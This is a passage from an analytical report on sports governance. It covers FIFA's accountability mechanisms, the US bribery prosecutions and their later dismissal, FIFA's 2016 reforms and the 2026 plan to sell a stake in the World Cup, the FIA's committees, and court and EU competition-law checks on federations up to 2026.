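Pielke had examined FIFA in 2013, before these events, using Grant and Keohane's seven accountability mechanisms. He gave the mechanisms no numerical scores, but his judgements effectively rank them.

| Mechanism | Pielke's judgement | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | None | The president answers only to a congress that the president leads |
| Supervisory | Almost none | Governments have no formal power over FIFA, and Switzerland had barely used its own |
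| Fiscal | Minimal | FIFA published audited accounts but not its leaders' pay, and it funds its members |
| Legal | The best opportunity | Courts are independent of FIFA, though only Swiss ones have direct authority over it |
| Market | Possible but unused | Sponsors complained in public and kept paying |
| Peer | None | Only the IOC is comparable, and it had shown no influence |
| Public reputational | Almost none | Most fans care about matches, not about who runs the sport |

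His evidence on the law included a lawsuit that the Belgian club Charleroi, backed by 18 large European clubs, brought over players injured on international duty. FIFA settled out of court, apparently because it feared losing under European law. He also noted that Adidas earned more than $2 billion from World Cup balls and shirts in 2010, which gave it a strong reason to remain a sponsor.

Pielke forecast that reform would probably come from a combination of indirect legal, market and public reputational pressure. Although he thought little of reputation, he expected it to work indirectly, with new scandals keeping FIFA in the news until some politician saw an advantage in acting. His model was the US Congress's 1999 threat to cut off the IOC's American sponsors. In *What are the prospects for FIFA reform?*, Pielke (2011) had expected such pressure to come from Europe, especially Britain.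 Two years later he still found it hard to imagine a member of Congress getting excited about football.

### How American prosecutors reached FIFA's officials

On 27 May 2015, two days before FIFA's presidential election, Swiss police arrested seven football officials at the Baur au Lac hotel in Zurich at the request of the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine FIFA Officials And Five Corporate Executives Indicted For Racketeering Conspiracy* (2015) announced 47 counts against 14 defendants over a 24-year scheme. Prosecutors alleged more than $150 million in bribes and kickbacks, according to JURIST's *Top FIFA officials charged with corruption* (2015).

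The United States charged individuals and companies rather than FIFA, which it treated as a victim, so it did not need jurisdiction over FIFA itself. Prosecutors relied mainly on honest services wire fraud. Under this theory, an official who takes a bribe cheats an employer of honest service, and the fraud is a federal crime if electronic transfers through the United States play an essential part in it. The official does not have to work for a government, so prosecutors avoided the obstacle they had met with the IOC.

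Two South American officials, Juan Ángel Napout and José Maria Marin, argued on appeal that their conduct was foreign. The court disagreed in 2020 because the bribe money tied their conduct to the United States. Patterson Belknap's *Circuit Upholds FIFA Convictions Denying Extraterritoriality and Vagueness Challenges* reported the court's finding that each had received about $2.5 million of $3.3 million in bribes through American accounts or in dollars wired from the United States. Some of Marin's share went into a New York account. DLA Piper (2020) explained that Napout often took his in cash after a money changer in Argentina had received the funds from American banks.

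Steptoe's *The FIFA Bribery Case* criticised this as an expansive reading of American jurisdiction, because so much of the world's business passes through an American bank or email server. The objection is a reasonable warning about future cases, but it is weaker against these two defendants, who received three-quarters of their bribes that way. One of the confederations in the case, CONCACAF (North and Central America and the Caribbean), also had its headquarters in the United States (WOSU Public Media, 2015).

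Prosecutors eventually charged more than 50 people and companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *World Cup Bribery Convictions at Risk as US Wins Dismissals* (2026). More than 30 pleaded guilty, and juries convicted three people and one company at two trials. Victims received at least $201 million.

Two days after the arrests, FIFA's members re-elected Blatter by 133 votes to 73. The vote was strong evidence that the congress would not remove him. Four days later, however, he announced that he would step down. In September Swiss prosecutors opened proceedings against him over a payment of CHF 2 million to Michel Platini, the president of UEFA. Four American sponsors, including Coca-Cola and McDonald's, then demanded that he leave at once. In December FIFA's ethics judges banned both men from football for eight years, though the bans were later reduced. Pieth's two-part ethics committee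 did punish a president, but only after prosecutors had uncovered the facts and the president had lost power.

### What later rulings did to the cases

The Swiss cases led to much less than the arrests had led people to expect. Federal prosecutors announced in May 2015 that they were investigating the 2018 and 2022 votes and had seized data and documents, NBC Los Angeles reported. No one was convicted of selling those votes. A Swiss court acquitted Blatter and Platini in 2022, and an appeal court acquitted them again in March 2025.

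Most of the American convictions still stand, but their legal basis has become less secure. In 2023 a jury convicted Hernán López, a former Fox executive, and Full Play, an Argentine marketing company, of bribing officials for broadcasting rights. The trial judge, Pamela Chen, acquitted them that September because the Supreme Court had narrowed the definition of honest services fraud in May. An appeals court ordered her to reinstate the convictions in July 2025, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025).

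The defendants turned to the Supreme Court, and in December 2025 the government gave up the case. One question was whether honest services fraud covers only bribery that some other law already prohibits (Sauer and Laing, 2025, *Brief for the United States*). This mattered because many countries had no law against bribing private officials. The Supreme Court set aside the appeal court's ruling in January 2026 without answering the question, and Chen dismissed the charges on 27 May, 11 years to the day after the Zurich arrests.

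*Judge dismisses bribery case involving FIFA* (Scannell, 2026) reported that the Brooklyn prosecutor Joseph Nocella said at the hearing that the case did not fit the administration's priorities, such as terrorism and trafficking. Political favour is another possible explanation, because FIFA had awarded President Trump its new peace prize days before the government changed course. A third is legal caution. Bloomberg Government's *US Attorney Dropped FIFA Bribery Case at Trump Official's Behest* (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that Solicitor General John Sauer overruled Nocella because Sauer was certain of losing in the Supreme Court. A career official in the Solicitor General's office had raised doubts about the case in 2023, under President Biden, which makes caution at least plausible. Favour could still have played a part, and nobody outside the government can tell how much each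 counted.

The government did not concede that the prosecution had been wrong. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Chen in a letter that the dismissal had no legal effect on other defendants' final convictions or on money already paid to victims. Several former officials have nevertheless asked her to erase their convictions through coram nobis, a rare procedure for reopening a case after the sentence is over. The government opposed five such requests in August (MLex, *US opposes FIFA officials' efforts to vacate corruption convictions*, 2026). No ruling on them is publicly known.

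That month, Full Play's father-and-son owners were expected to admit paying tens of millions of dollars in bribes, according to MLex's *Heads of sports marketing firms to admit in US to paying bribes*. Law360's *DPAs At Hand For Argentine Media Co. Bosses In FIFA Case* reported that prosecutors planned to offer them deferred prosecution agreements, under which the government normally drops charges if defendants keep to agreed terms. The legal theory may be in doubt, but there is much less doubt that the payments were made.

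### The forecast and the part played by luck

Pielke was right that the law would reach FIFA indirectly, and that no mechanism inside FIFA would remove its leaders. But he expected British legislators to apply the pressure by threatening sponsors, and instead US prosecutors charged officials directly. Market and reputational pressure mattered less than he had forecast. Years of bad press and the loss of two sponsors had not made Blatter resign. He announced his resignation within a week of the arrests, and sponsors made their strongest demands only after Swiss prosecutors had named him as a suspect.

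The case also depended a good deal on luck. Chuck Blazer, CONCACAF's general secretary and a member of FIFA's Executive Committee, was an American living in New York who had not filed tax returns for years. Facing prosecution, he agreed to cooperate, and he secretly pleaded guilty in 2013. If Blazer had paid his taxes, or if CONCACAF had been based outside the United States, investigators would have found it much harder to get an insider to talk. The charges centred on tournaments in the Americas, where the dollar payments and the witnesses were, but officials elsewhere may have behaved just as badly.

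Timing also helped the prosecution, because most of the guilty pleas came before the Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2023. Defendants charged after that would have had more reason to fight. Still, luck explains when and where the case began better than why it succeeded, because officials who take large bribes for decades in dollars, the main currency of world trade, give prosecutors many chances to find them.

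## How later reforms fared at FIFA and motor sport's FIA, 2016 to 2026

On 26 February 2016, nine months after the Zurich arrests, FIFA's congress adopted most of the limits on its leaders that it had resisted under Blatter. It also elected Gianni Infantino, then UEFA's general secretary, as president. American prosecutors were still treating FIFA as the victim of its own officials, which gave the members a strong reason to support reform.

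| Reform | What FIFA adopted | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Council separated from administration | An elected Council of 37 sets strategy, while the secretary general and staff run the business | The old Executive Committee made policy and also had a hand in commercial deals |
| Term limits | Three terms of four years for the president and Council members | Presidencies of 24 and 17 years |
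| Integrity checks | A central committee vets candidates for the Council | Confederations vetted their own nominees |
| Independent committee members | Outsiders fill at least half the seats on the finance, development and governance committees | Leaders handed out grants with no outsider watching |
| Published pay | FIFA discloses each year what it pays its president, Council members and secretary general | Under Blatter, FIFA had refused to disclose this |

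In December 2022 the Council loosened the term limit by deciding that Infantino's first three years did not count, because he had been finishing Blatter's term. He can therefore stay until 2031, for a total of 15 years, two fewer than Blatter. The 2016 reform had also cut the number of standing committees from 26 to nine, because seats on them were an easy way to reward loyal officials. In 2024 the congress raised the number to 35.

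### The overseers replaced in 2017

A committee's independence depends on how its members are appointed and removed. In May 2016, less than three months after the reforms, FIFA's congress gave the Council the power, for one year, to appoint and dismiss committee members. Domenico Scala, who chaired the audit and compliance committee and had designed much of the reform, resigned in protest because the Council could now remove the people who investigated it. FIFA replied that Scala had misread the measure, which it said was meant to fill posts on the new committees quickly.

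A year later the Council declined to nominate three of the most important overseers for another term: Cornel Borbély, who had succeeded Garcia as chief ethics investigator; Eckert, who was still the chief ethics judge; and Miguel Maduro, a Portuguese law professor who had chaired the governance committee for less than a year. In that time Maduro's committee had barred Vitaly Mutko, by then Russia's deputy prime minister, from standing again for the Council because it judged that a government minister could not be politically neutral. Maduro later told a British parliamentary committee that FIFA's leaders had pressed for Mutko to be allowed to stand.

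FIFA said that it had dismissed nobody, since the men's terms had ended, and that it wanted committees with more women and a wider spread of countries. The new appointments partly support the claim about diversity. All three departing men were European, and their successors included a Colombian woman, María Claudia Rojas, and an Indian judge, Mukul Mudgal. But the new chief ethics judge, Vassilios Skouris, was a Greek man, so his appointment did little for diversity, though he was well qualified as a former president of the European Court of Justice. Borbély and Eckert said they were leaving hundreds of open cases behind. Whatever the Council's motives, their successors now knew that it could end their work without accusing them of anything.

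Rankings of federations did not reflect this. The Utrecht political scientist Arnout Geeraert scores federations on 309 yes-or-no questions about their rules and practices. *Power without brakes* (Geeraert, 2025) reports that FIFA scored 61 per cent in 2018, a year after the replacements, with full marks for enforcing its ethics code. World Athletics scored 17 per cent on that item, although its new integrity unit would soon charge the president of a national federation. The scores mostly measure whether a safeguard exists, and FIFA's still existed. Neither federation had an independent board member.

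### The plan to sell a stake in the World Cup

On 28 July 2026, nine days after the World Cup final, FIFA confirmed press reports that Infantino wanted to bring private investors into its tournaments. A new company, FIFA Forward Enterprise (FFE), would hold the broadcasting, sponsorship, ticketing and licensing rights and run the competitions. According to Insider Sport's *FIFA World Cup sell-off* (2026), investors would pay up to $4.2 billion for about 20 per cent of FFE. The expected lead investor was a fund set up by Joshua Kushner, whose brother is President Trump's son-in-law.

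The plan needed the votes of 106 of FIFA's 211 member associations. Each association could claim a one-off payment of $20 million, financed by the sale, if it opted in by 19 September. If all of them had claimed it, the payments would have totalled $4.22 billion, slightly more than the investors were to put in, so the sale would have raised money mainly for the associations that had to approve it.

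Hardly anyone who was supposed to oversee such a plan had heard of it. The Times reported that Infantino had not consulted Council members. FIFA's chief operating officer, Kevin Lamour, told the Associated Press that the plan was "the project of one person" and that staff had been deceived for months. Arsène Wenger, FIFA's head of football development, learned of it from the press. Carlos Cordeiro, an adviser to Infantino and a former Goldman Sachs banker, resigned and called the plan a bad deal for a body with billions in reserves and no debt. FIFA said it had consulted the Trump administration, but Trump said he had not discussed the plan with Infantino.

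The plan lasted three more days. On 30 July UEFA's 55 associations voted unanimously to boycott every FIFA competition if the plan went ahead. CONCACAF rejected it the same day, complaining that the relevant FIFA bodies had neither reviewed nor approved it and that the deadline was artificially short. The Asian confederation rejected it on 31 July. The three confederations had 143 member associations, and although a few of those do not belong to FIFA, the remaining confederations could supply at most 75 votes. Infantino withdrew the plan on the night of 31 July.

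On 10 August the three confederations accused Infantino of deception and demanded a review by a fully independent third party. They had also begun early talks about holding their own tournaments in case a boycott became necessary. A week later FIFA told its staff that Lamour no longer worked there.

### Complaints, an apology and a working group

FIFA admitted errors but no breach of its rules. According to Le360's *FIFA says Rabat meeting was ‘positive and constructive’ after scrapping FFE proposal* (2026), FIFA said after a meeting of Infantino and senior staff that it had never meant to exclude the Council or the members, that both would have had to approve the plan, and that everything done so far had complied with its regulations. If FIFA is right, its regulations let a president negotiate the sale of a fifth of the World Cup business before telling the Council, the elected body that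 sets strategy.

FairSquare, a human rights group, complained to FIFA's ethics committee in December 2025 and filed a broader complaint in September 2026. According to Brown (2026), in *Infantino pressure builds as ethics and EU challenges converge*, the second complaint listed eight incidents, some of them concerning Infantino's relationship with Trump, and more than 100,000 people backed it. FairSquare had also complained to the IOC. The law firm Fox Mandal reported that the IOC's ethics commission found the matter outside its jurisdiction because it concerned FIFA's own governance.

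In October the Norwegian football association, a voting member of FIFA, made two filings of its own (Brown, 2026, *Norwegian FA challenges FIFA leadership with twin committee filings*). It asked the ethics committee to examine Infantino's conduct and asked the audit committee whether FIFA's controls had worked. Both filings covered FFE, the peace prize for Trump, and FIFA's decision during the World Cup to lift the suspension of the American forward Folarin Balogun. FIFA denies that Infantino intervened in the Balogun case. No finding on any of these complaints is publicly known.

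UEFA went outside football on 27 August, asking an American federal court for documents and testimony from FIFA's entities in Florida to support a criminal complaint it was preparing in Switzerland, CBS News' *UEFA preparing criminal complaint against FIFA's Infantino* reported. According to Martinez's *UEFA Prepares Criminal Complaint Against FIFA’s Gianni Infantino*, UEFA alleged that Infantino had priced the stake without an open auction or an independent valuation. FIFA did have a valuation from the bank J.P. Morgan, but the same bank was to bring in further investors, so it had an interest in the deal.

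In September, Infantino offered reforms that included an external review of how FIFA handles major strategic projects and a consultation of its members. Brown (2026) reported in *Germany and Wales push for deeper FIFA overhaul* that two critics found this too narrow. Noel Mooney, who runs the Welsh association, pointed out that the offer dealt with strategic projects and did not mention reform of FIFA itself. Bernd Neuendorf, president of the German association, called the offer a ploy to win re-election.

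The Council met on 15 October for the first time since the plan came out. Infantino apologised for mistakes in consultation and communication, and FIFA promised that FFE would never return in any form. The Council set up a governance working group and commissioned reviews of the peace prize and of disciplinary procedures. Gallagher (2026), in *Infantino apology fails to quell FIFA leadership challenge*, reported that Debbie Hewitt, the English association's chair and a Council member, was still asking for the FFE documents eleven weeks after the plan collapsed. She argued that Council members needed them to meet their legal duties to FIFA, which the Council is supposed to supervise.

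### The price of 211 votes

At the same meeting, FIFA's administration proposed using the surplus from the 2026 World Cup to give each association $25 million for 2027 to 2030. The originally planned figure was $10 million, according to *FIFA Council meets as Infantino faces funding and governance scrutiny* (Gallagher, 2026). The extra $15 million for each of 211 associations would cost $3.165 billion. The congress that will vote on the money in March 2027 will also elect the president.

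That figure needs some context, because FIFA had already raised the offer in July and Infantino's opponents had made an offer too.

| Offer for 2027 to 2030 | Per association | Cost for 211 |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan (reports differ) | $8 million or $10 million | $1.69 billion or $2.11 billion |
| Infantino, July, with FFE | $20 million whatever the vote, plus an optional $20 million | $8.44 billion |
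| UEFA and CONCACAF, September | The promised $20 million, plus a one-off $10 million | $6.33 billion |
| FIFA administration, October | $25 million | $5.28 billion |

The October proposal adds only $5 million per association, or about $1.06 billion in total, to the $20 million that FIFA had promised each association in July whether or not it supported FFE. This increase is also smaller than the opposition's offer. Dunbar (2026), in *Infantino's opponents at FIFA call for $10M payments to federations*, thought the September letter was meant to reassure members that their funding would rise even without Infantino. Both camps were using promises of money from the same surplus to seek the same associations' votes.

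Equal payments buy little loyalty, but Infantino still benefits from proposing them because he can present the increase as his own achievement, as he did in October. The greater risk lies in the conditions. FIFA has not yet decided who qualifies for the money, who approves each payment and who audits it. Those terms go to the Council in December and then to the congress, so the $25 million remains a proposal. If the final rules let the leadership delay or refuse payments case by case, the programme could work like Blatter's discretionary grants.

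The whole programme would cost $6.35 billion, including $99 million for each of the six confederations. It relies on an unaudited forecast and would leave $1.7 billion in hard reserves. Brown (2026) reports in *UEFA and Concacaf press FIFA over US$2bn funding proposal* that UEFA and CONCACAF considered reserves of about $2.3 billion prudent.

Several reports from August describe more personal offers, which would be more serious if true. Jordan's football president, Prince Ali bin Al Hussein, alleged that FIFA had offered to help recover money owed to his association in return for an endorsement, and he called the offer blackmail. FIFA declined to comment. The Times reported that Infantino had offered Morocco the 2030 World Cup final in return for a public statement of support. FIFA called that report false. Sky News reported that FIFA had sent some associations endorsement letters with their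 president's name and signature already filled in.

### Infantino's case and the election

Infantino's defenders answer that the process was democratic. FFE was a proposal, FIFA would have kept about 80 per cent of the company, and the plan could not have gone ahead without a majority of the members. The members objected, so he dropped it. He told the confederations that the investors' money would have added to what FIFA could responsibly pay from its own resources. FIFA also accused its critics of trying to achieve by insinuation what they could not win in an election.

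His supporters also have a case on money. When he took office, the basic grant was about $1 million per association for four years, so $25 million would be a huge increase for a federation that struggles to pay for pitches and coaches. Under him, FIFA has distributed $4.6 billion through its main development programme and enlarged the World Cup to 48 teams, with more places for Africa. Patrice Motsepe, the African confederation's president, praised his loyalty to the continent, and Mauritania's federation president said he was the right person to continue. Richer European associations can more easily afford to put governance first. UEFA is not a neutral critic, because it sells its own tournaments and competes with FIFA for dates and sponsors.

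Three candidates submitted nominations by the 18 November deadline for FIFA's presidential election, to be held in Rabat on 18 March 2027. Infantino faces Philippe Diallo, the president of the French federation, whom UEFA supports, and Kohzo Tashima, a former president of the Japanese federation. Gallagher (2026) explained in *FIFA receives three presidential bids as Infantino faces challengers* that each candidate needed letters from at least five associations and must still pass eligibility and integrity checks. FIFA must announce the admitted candidates by 18 February. Infantino stood unopposed in 2019 and 2023, so this would be his first contested election since 2016.

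Infantino is the clear favourite. On 24 November Aouna, in *Infantino plus que jamais proche d'une large victoire face à Diallo*, counted the support of all 54 African associations, all ten in South America and perhaps 25 in the Caribbean. Those 89 votes are 17 short of a majority, and Asia could supply the rest. With three candidates, a first-round win requires two-thirds of the vote, or 141 if every association votes. Such counts rest on declared intentions, and each association decides its own vote. Japan nominated Tashima although the Asian confederation had endorsed Infantino. But the same freedom helps Infantino in the Caribbean, where he campaigned in August although CONCACAF's president had asked him to stay away, and Blatter won in much the same way in 1998.

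The Express Tribune's *Infantino faces challenge from France's Diallo, Japan's Tashima* (2026) reported that Diallo wanted to join forces with Tashima, who was willing to talk but unsure that a single candidacy was the better tactic.

### Why the confederations could stop a plan but not a president

Opposing FFE was much safer for a confederation than for a lone association. A confederation has staff who can read a financial proposal, it can organise a joint vote within a day or two, and no member has to object alone. UEFA also earns money from its own tournaments, so its members depend less on FIFA's grants. And a World Cup without European teams would have been worth far less to any investor, which made the boycott threat believable.

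The need for a majority also helped. FIFA's defenders are right that the members' vote was a real safeguard, because without it the confederations would have had nothing to block. But it worked only because someone leaked the plan. Nobody can say how the associations would have voted if they had first learned of the plan from a letter that offered $20 million and set a deadline.

In Grant and Keohane's terms, the confederations acted as a check on the plan but did not hold anyone to account for it. The only senior officials known to have lost their posts over FFE are Cordeiro, who resigned, and Lamour, who had criticised it. The alliance did not last. The Asian confederation helped to defeat the plan in July and signed the letter about deception in August, then endorsed Infantino's re-election in October. Its members had good reason to oppose the sale of a shared asset, but once the sale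 was off, they had much less reason to oppose a president who was about to increase their funding.

FIFA's 2016 safeguards did less. The separation of the Council from the administration failed because the president developed a commercial project himself, without the knowledge of the Council or much of the senior staff. The independent committees gave no public warning. Play the Game's *FIFA’s latest crisis shows why sport needs independent oversight* (2026) credits investigative journalism with exposing the plan, and cites Maduro's argument that rules do not create accountability without independent institutions to enforce them. It proposes a permanent outside regulator for sport. Publishing the president's pay, $4.6 million in 2025, gave critics a figure to question, and they now dispute whether it is complete. The disclosures reportedly left out about £1.3 million paid by the American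 company that ran the World Cup. FIFA denies that it pays its president a second salary or has failed to disclose anything.

Brett and Tomlinson anticipated much of this in *(Mis)governing world football?* (2025). They concluded that the 2016 reforms strengthened the rules by which stakeholders could hold FIFA to account, but that the leadership could still capture FIFA's democratic processes, exploit its monopoly over lucrative contracts and evade regulatory controls. FFE closely fits the point about monopoly, because only a monopolist could sell a share in the World Cup. It fits the point about democratic capture less well, because an offer of $20 million to each voter failed to win a majority. Money therefore does not decide every vote in the congress, but it may be enough to keep a president in office, and the March vote will test that.

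Outsiders with legal powers may yet do more. Democrats won control of the US House of Representatives in the November 2026 midterms. Jamie Raskin, who is in line to chair the House judiciary committee, could then try to make FIFA hand over records of its dealings with Trump, according to *Infantino faces prospect of US subpoenas as FIFA draws tax complaint* (Gallagher, 2026).

### Motor sport's FIA

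The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which regulates Formula One and other motor sport, has an ethics committee, an audit committee and a code of conduct, much like FIFA. In 2025, Geeraert gave the FIA 45 per cent overall and 41 per cent for internal accountability. Geeraert also traced who controls each committee, which is more useful than the scores.

Anyone investigating the FIA's president would work under either the president or a political ally. Since the statutes changed in 2024, the ethics committee has reported its findings to the president, who decides whether to pursue, suspend or close a case. The Senate, which supervises the FIA's finances, elects the audit committee on the president's proposal. That committee reviews the accounts when asked to by the Senate's president, who comes from the FIA president's electoral list.

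The FIA's president, Mohammed Ben Sulayem, planned a fund of about $1.5 million for member clubs entitled to vote in the 2025 election. The sum is tiny by FIFA's standards, but an audit committee is most needed when a president gives money to voters. In 2024 the committee's chairman, Bertrand Badré, and another member, Tom Purves, questioned the fund, and the FIA removed both men that June. The compliance officer left a few months later after similar tensions. In April 2025 the deputy president for sport, Robert Reid, resigned over what he called a breakdown in governance standards.

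The FIA's rules also make it hard to stand against a president. A candidate must present a complete list of deputy presidents, vice-presidents and a Senate president, from different regions, and nobody may appear on two lists. In 2025 the only eligible person from South America, Fabiana Ecclestone, was on Ben Sulayem's list. No rival could put together a valid list, so he won unopposed that December.

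The FIA has rejected the criticism. It called its presidential election a structured and democratic process and said that the regional requirements had applied to earlier elections too. It had presented the changes to the ethics committee as protection against interference by the administration. Ben Sulayem did not invent the list system, but an old rule can still prevent a contest, and keeping the staff out of ethics cases does not make the committee independent of the president. Geeraert's evidence also has limits. He relied on documents and anonymous insiders for the scores and on press reports for the dismissals, and his comparisons with other federations use figures from 2018 and 2019. A single case is not enough to support his claim that the FIA's design makes the concentration of power inevitable.

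Some FIA members protested. The Austrian motoring club warned that repeated failings had damaged the FIA's credibility, and the chair of Motorsport UK, David Richards, complained of gag orders and exclusion from meetings. But the FIA has no equivalent of UEFA, which runs its own tournaments and has a block of 55 votes. Formula One's teams and promoter have money, but the member clubs elect the president. Infantino's challengers each needed five letters of support to enter the race, while Ben Sulayem's needed a full leadership team that included a South American other than the one on his list.

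## Courts, competition law and public regulators as outside checks, 1993 to 2026

An athlete who thinks a federation has acted unlawfully usually cannot sue it in an ordinary court. The dispute goes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne. The athlete can then appeal only to Switzerland's highest court, the Federal Tribunal, and only on narrow grounds. For decades this kept most sporting rules away from judges who might have struck them down. Since 2018, European judges have opened several ways around this system.

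### A tribunal that the IOC founded and paid for

Samaranch had the idea of a sports court in 1981, soon after becoming IOC president, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *History of the CAS*. The court opened in 1984 with up to 60 arbitrators. The IOC, the international federations and the national Olympic committees appointed 15 each, and the IOC's president chose the other 15 from outside those groups. The IOC paid all the running costs, and only its members could change the court's statute.

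The founders intended CAS to be voluntary. In 1991, however, CAS published a model clause for federations' statutes that sent every dispute to CAS and ruled out the ordinary courts. The International Equestrian Federation adopted it first, and all the Olympic federations now have a similar clause. Athletes accept the clause when they take out a licence or enter an event, and those who refuse cannot compete.

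Elmar Gundel, a rider whom the equestrian federation had suspended in a horse-doping case, was one of the first people bound by the clause. CAS cut his suspension from three months to one. Gundel then asked the Federal Tribunal to set the decision aside because CAS was not independent. The judges ruled against him in March 1993 because the equestrian federation gave CAS no instructions and had supplied only three of its arbitrators. But they added that CAS's independence would be in serious doubt if the IOC were a party, because the IOC funded CAS, controlled its statute and had the power to appoint its members.

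The sports bodies responded in 1994 by creating a foundation, the International Council of Arbitration for Sport (ICAS), to run and finance CAS in the IOC's place. This separated CAS from the IOC, but it remained closely tied to organised sport. The IOC and three umbrella groups, representing the summer federations, the winter federations and the national Olympic committees, signed the founding agreement, but no athletes' organisation did. Sports bodies chose 12 of ICAS's 20 members, those 12 chose four more to protect athletes' interests, and the 16 chose the last four.

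ICAS appoints the arbitrators for renewable four-year terms, many of them on the proposal of sports bodies. Each side in a case picks one arbitrator from the list. In an appeal against a federation's decision, an official elected by ICAS normally picks the third, who chairs the panel. Sports bodies have therefore had far more influence than their opponents in a typical dispute over who could hear it. This does not show that any particular arbitrator has favoured a federation, and CAS does rule against powerful bodies, as when it halved WADA's sanctions on Russia.

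Two Russian skiers, Larissa Lazutina and Olga Danilova, challenged the independence of the reformed CAS after it upheld their disqualification at the 2002 Winter Olympics. This time the IOC was a party to the case. In 2003 the Swiss Federal Tribunal held that CAS was not "the vassal of the IOC" and observed that no viable alternative seemed to exist. The lack of an alternative is a poor argument for independence, because the federations' own arbitration clauses had left athletes with no other forum.

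The Federal Tribunal can set aside an international award on only five grounds: the panel was improperly formed, it was wrong about its jurisdiction, it decided more or less than the parties had asked, it denied them equal treatment or a hearing, or the award violates public policy. The court does not check whether the arbitrators got the facts right or applied the rules correctly. In 2020 it overturned the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang's eight-year doping ban because of the panel chairman's tweets about Chinese people, and a new panel then banned him for just over four years. Challenges to the substance of an award succeed much less often. The court did not annul a CAS award for violating substantive public policy until 2012, when FIFA was threatening the Brazilian footballer Matuzalem with an indefinite ban unless he paid a former club about €12 million.

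### What the human rights court required of Switzerland

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against states, so athletes cannot sue a federation there, but they can complain about Switzerland, whose judges let the CAS awards stand.

In October 2018, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on two athletes' complaints against Switzerland over proceedings at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, had received a two-year ban in 2009 because of abnormal blood values. Adrian Mutu, a Romanian footballer, had to pay Chelsea more than €17 million after the club dismissed him over a positive cocaine test. The court held that if people must accept a tribunal in order to practise their profession, the tribunal must give them the fair-trial rights they would have in court. Pechstein had to accept CAS to compete professionally,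 and CAS had refused her a public hearing, so Switzerland had violated her rights. The court rejected Mutu's complaint. The majority found CAS independent enough, but two of the seven judges disagreed because of the sports bodies' influence over the list of arbitrators.

CAS changed its rules so that athletes could ask for public hearings in disciplinary cases. Pechstein received €8,000 from Switzerland, and her ban stood. She also sued the skating union in Germany, where the case reached the constitutional court and was sent back to a lower court. The two sides settled in 2025, 16 years after the ban.

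Caster Semenya, a South African runner, challenged a 2018 rule that required some women with differences of sex development to lower their testosterone to compete over certain distances. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) upheld the rule by two votes to one, and the Swiss Federal Tribunal declined to intervene. In July 2025 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, its highest formation, held by 15 votes to two that the Swiss review had not been rigorous enough. Under the ruling, when a private body imposes arbitration and an athlete's basic rights are at stake, the state court reviewing the award must examine the case closely.

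The Grand Chamber did not decide whether the rule was discriminatory, because it found those complaints fell outside Switzerland's jurisdiction. The ruling therefore improved the procedure for future athletes but did not allow Semenya to resume her career. Within weeks, World Athletics approved a stricter eligibility rule based on a genetic test.

### Why competition law applies to a federation

A promoter who wants to stage a football tournament needs permission from FIFA or UEFA, which sell tournaments of their own. They regulate a market in which they also compete, so they can use a rule about player safety or the calendar to keep a competitor out.

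EU competition law forbids the abuse of a dominant position and agreements that restrict competition. It allows a federation to combine the two roles but limits how the federation may use them. The law covers a federation's economic activity in the EU's market even if the federation is a non-profit or is based in Switzerland.

For a long time, EU law constrained sports federations less than their complaints suggested. Zglinski (2025), in *Reforming Football*, shows that apart from Bosman, the 1995 transfer ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union mostly upheld sporting rules or required only minor changes. Its approach changed on 21 December 2023, when it decided three sports cases. Two of those cases, and another decided in 2024, dealt directly with a federation's power to exclude.

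| Ruling | Facts | Principle | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Skating Union, 2023 | Two Dutch speed skaters risked a lifetime ban if they raced in a private event planned in Dubai | A federation may not punish athletes for joining a rival's event under rules that leave approval to its own discretion | The European Commission's 2017 decision against the union's rules stood |
| Superleague, 2023 | Twelve leading clubs announced a breakaway league in 2021, and FIFA and UEFA had threatened to exclude such clubs and their players | A body that sells tournaments may require approval of rival ones only under clear and fair criteria set in advance | UEFA rewrote its approval rules for all 55 of its associations, and the league has never played a match |
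| Diarra, 2024 | FIFA ordered Lassana Diarra to pay €10.5 million after Lokomotiv Moscow ended his contract, and a Belgian club withdrew its offer because it might have had to share the bill | A federation may protect contracts, but not by making it so risky to hire a player that clubs stop trying | FIFA issued interim transfer rules within three months |

The shift in the burden of proof may matter more than any of these results. Judges used to assume that a federation's rules benefited sport. In the Superleague case, the Court asked for evidence of "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains". In the third case decided that day, brought by the club Royal Antwerp, it said football bodies could require teams to include locally trained players only if they could show that the requirement really encouraged training.

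The Court did not require UEFA to approve the Super League, and UEFA can still refuse a closed competition if it has published suitable criteria. The Super League's founders were some of the richest clubs in Europe, and they wanted guaranteed places for themselves. Competition law protects market access for any excluded challenger, including one that might govern the sport worse than UEFA.

### RFC Seraing and the return to ordinary courts

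These rights gave little protection to anyone whose dispute had to end at CAS, because the Swiss Federal Tribunal does not treat EU competition law as part of public policy. The Belgian club RFC Seraing challenged this arrangement. In 2015 it had made a deal giving Doyen, a Maltese finance company, an economic interest in some of its players' transfers. FIFA, which prohibits such deals, banned the club from registering players. CAS reviewed FIFA's rule under EU law and largely upheld the ban, Sportlegis (2025) reported, and the Federal Tribunal left the award in place. Belgian law then treated the award as final.

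On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a sports arbitration award could not yet be treated as final. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-600/23* (2025), notes that federations generally impose arbitration on athletes and clubs, who do not freely accept it. Federations may still impose it, but if the dispute concerns economic activity in the EU, a national court must be able to review in depth whether the award complies with the fundamental rules of EU law, including competition law.

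Wolters Kluwer's *The CJEU's Judgment in RFC Seraing v. FIFA* sets out what this requires. The national court must raise such points itself if the parties do not. It can accept the arbitrators' findings of fact but must check how they interpreted and applied the law. It must also be able to order temporary measures, award compensation and prohibit the conduct in future. Merely refusing to enforce an award would not help an athlete, since federations rarely need a court to carry out a suspension.

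The same article criticises the judgment for making sports awards less final, and doubts that it fits the treaty under which states enforce arbitral awards. The first criticism is sound, because twenty-seven national court systems could disagree about one transfer rule, and uniformity was the best argument for a single sports tribunal. The Court of Justice of the European Union can settle such disagreements, but slowly. In *Royal Football Club Seraing SA v Fédération internationale de football association (FIFA)* (2025), it answered the Belgian question 22 months after receiving it in October 2023.

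### The European Leagues' complaint against FIFA

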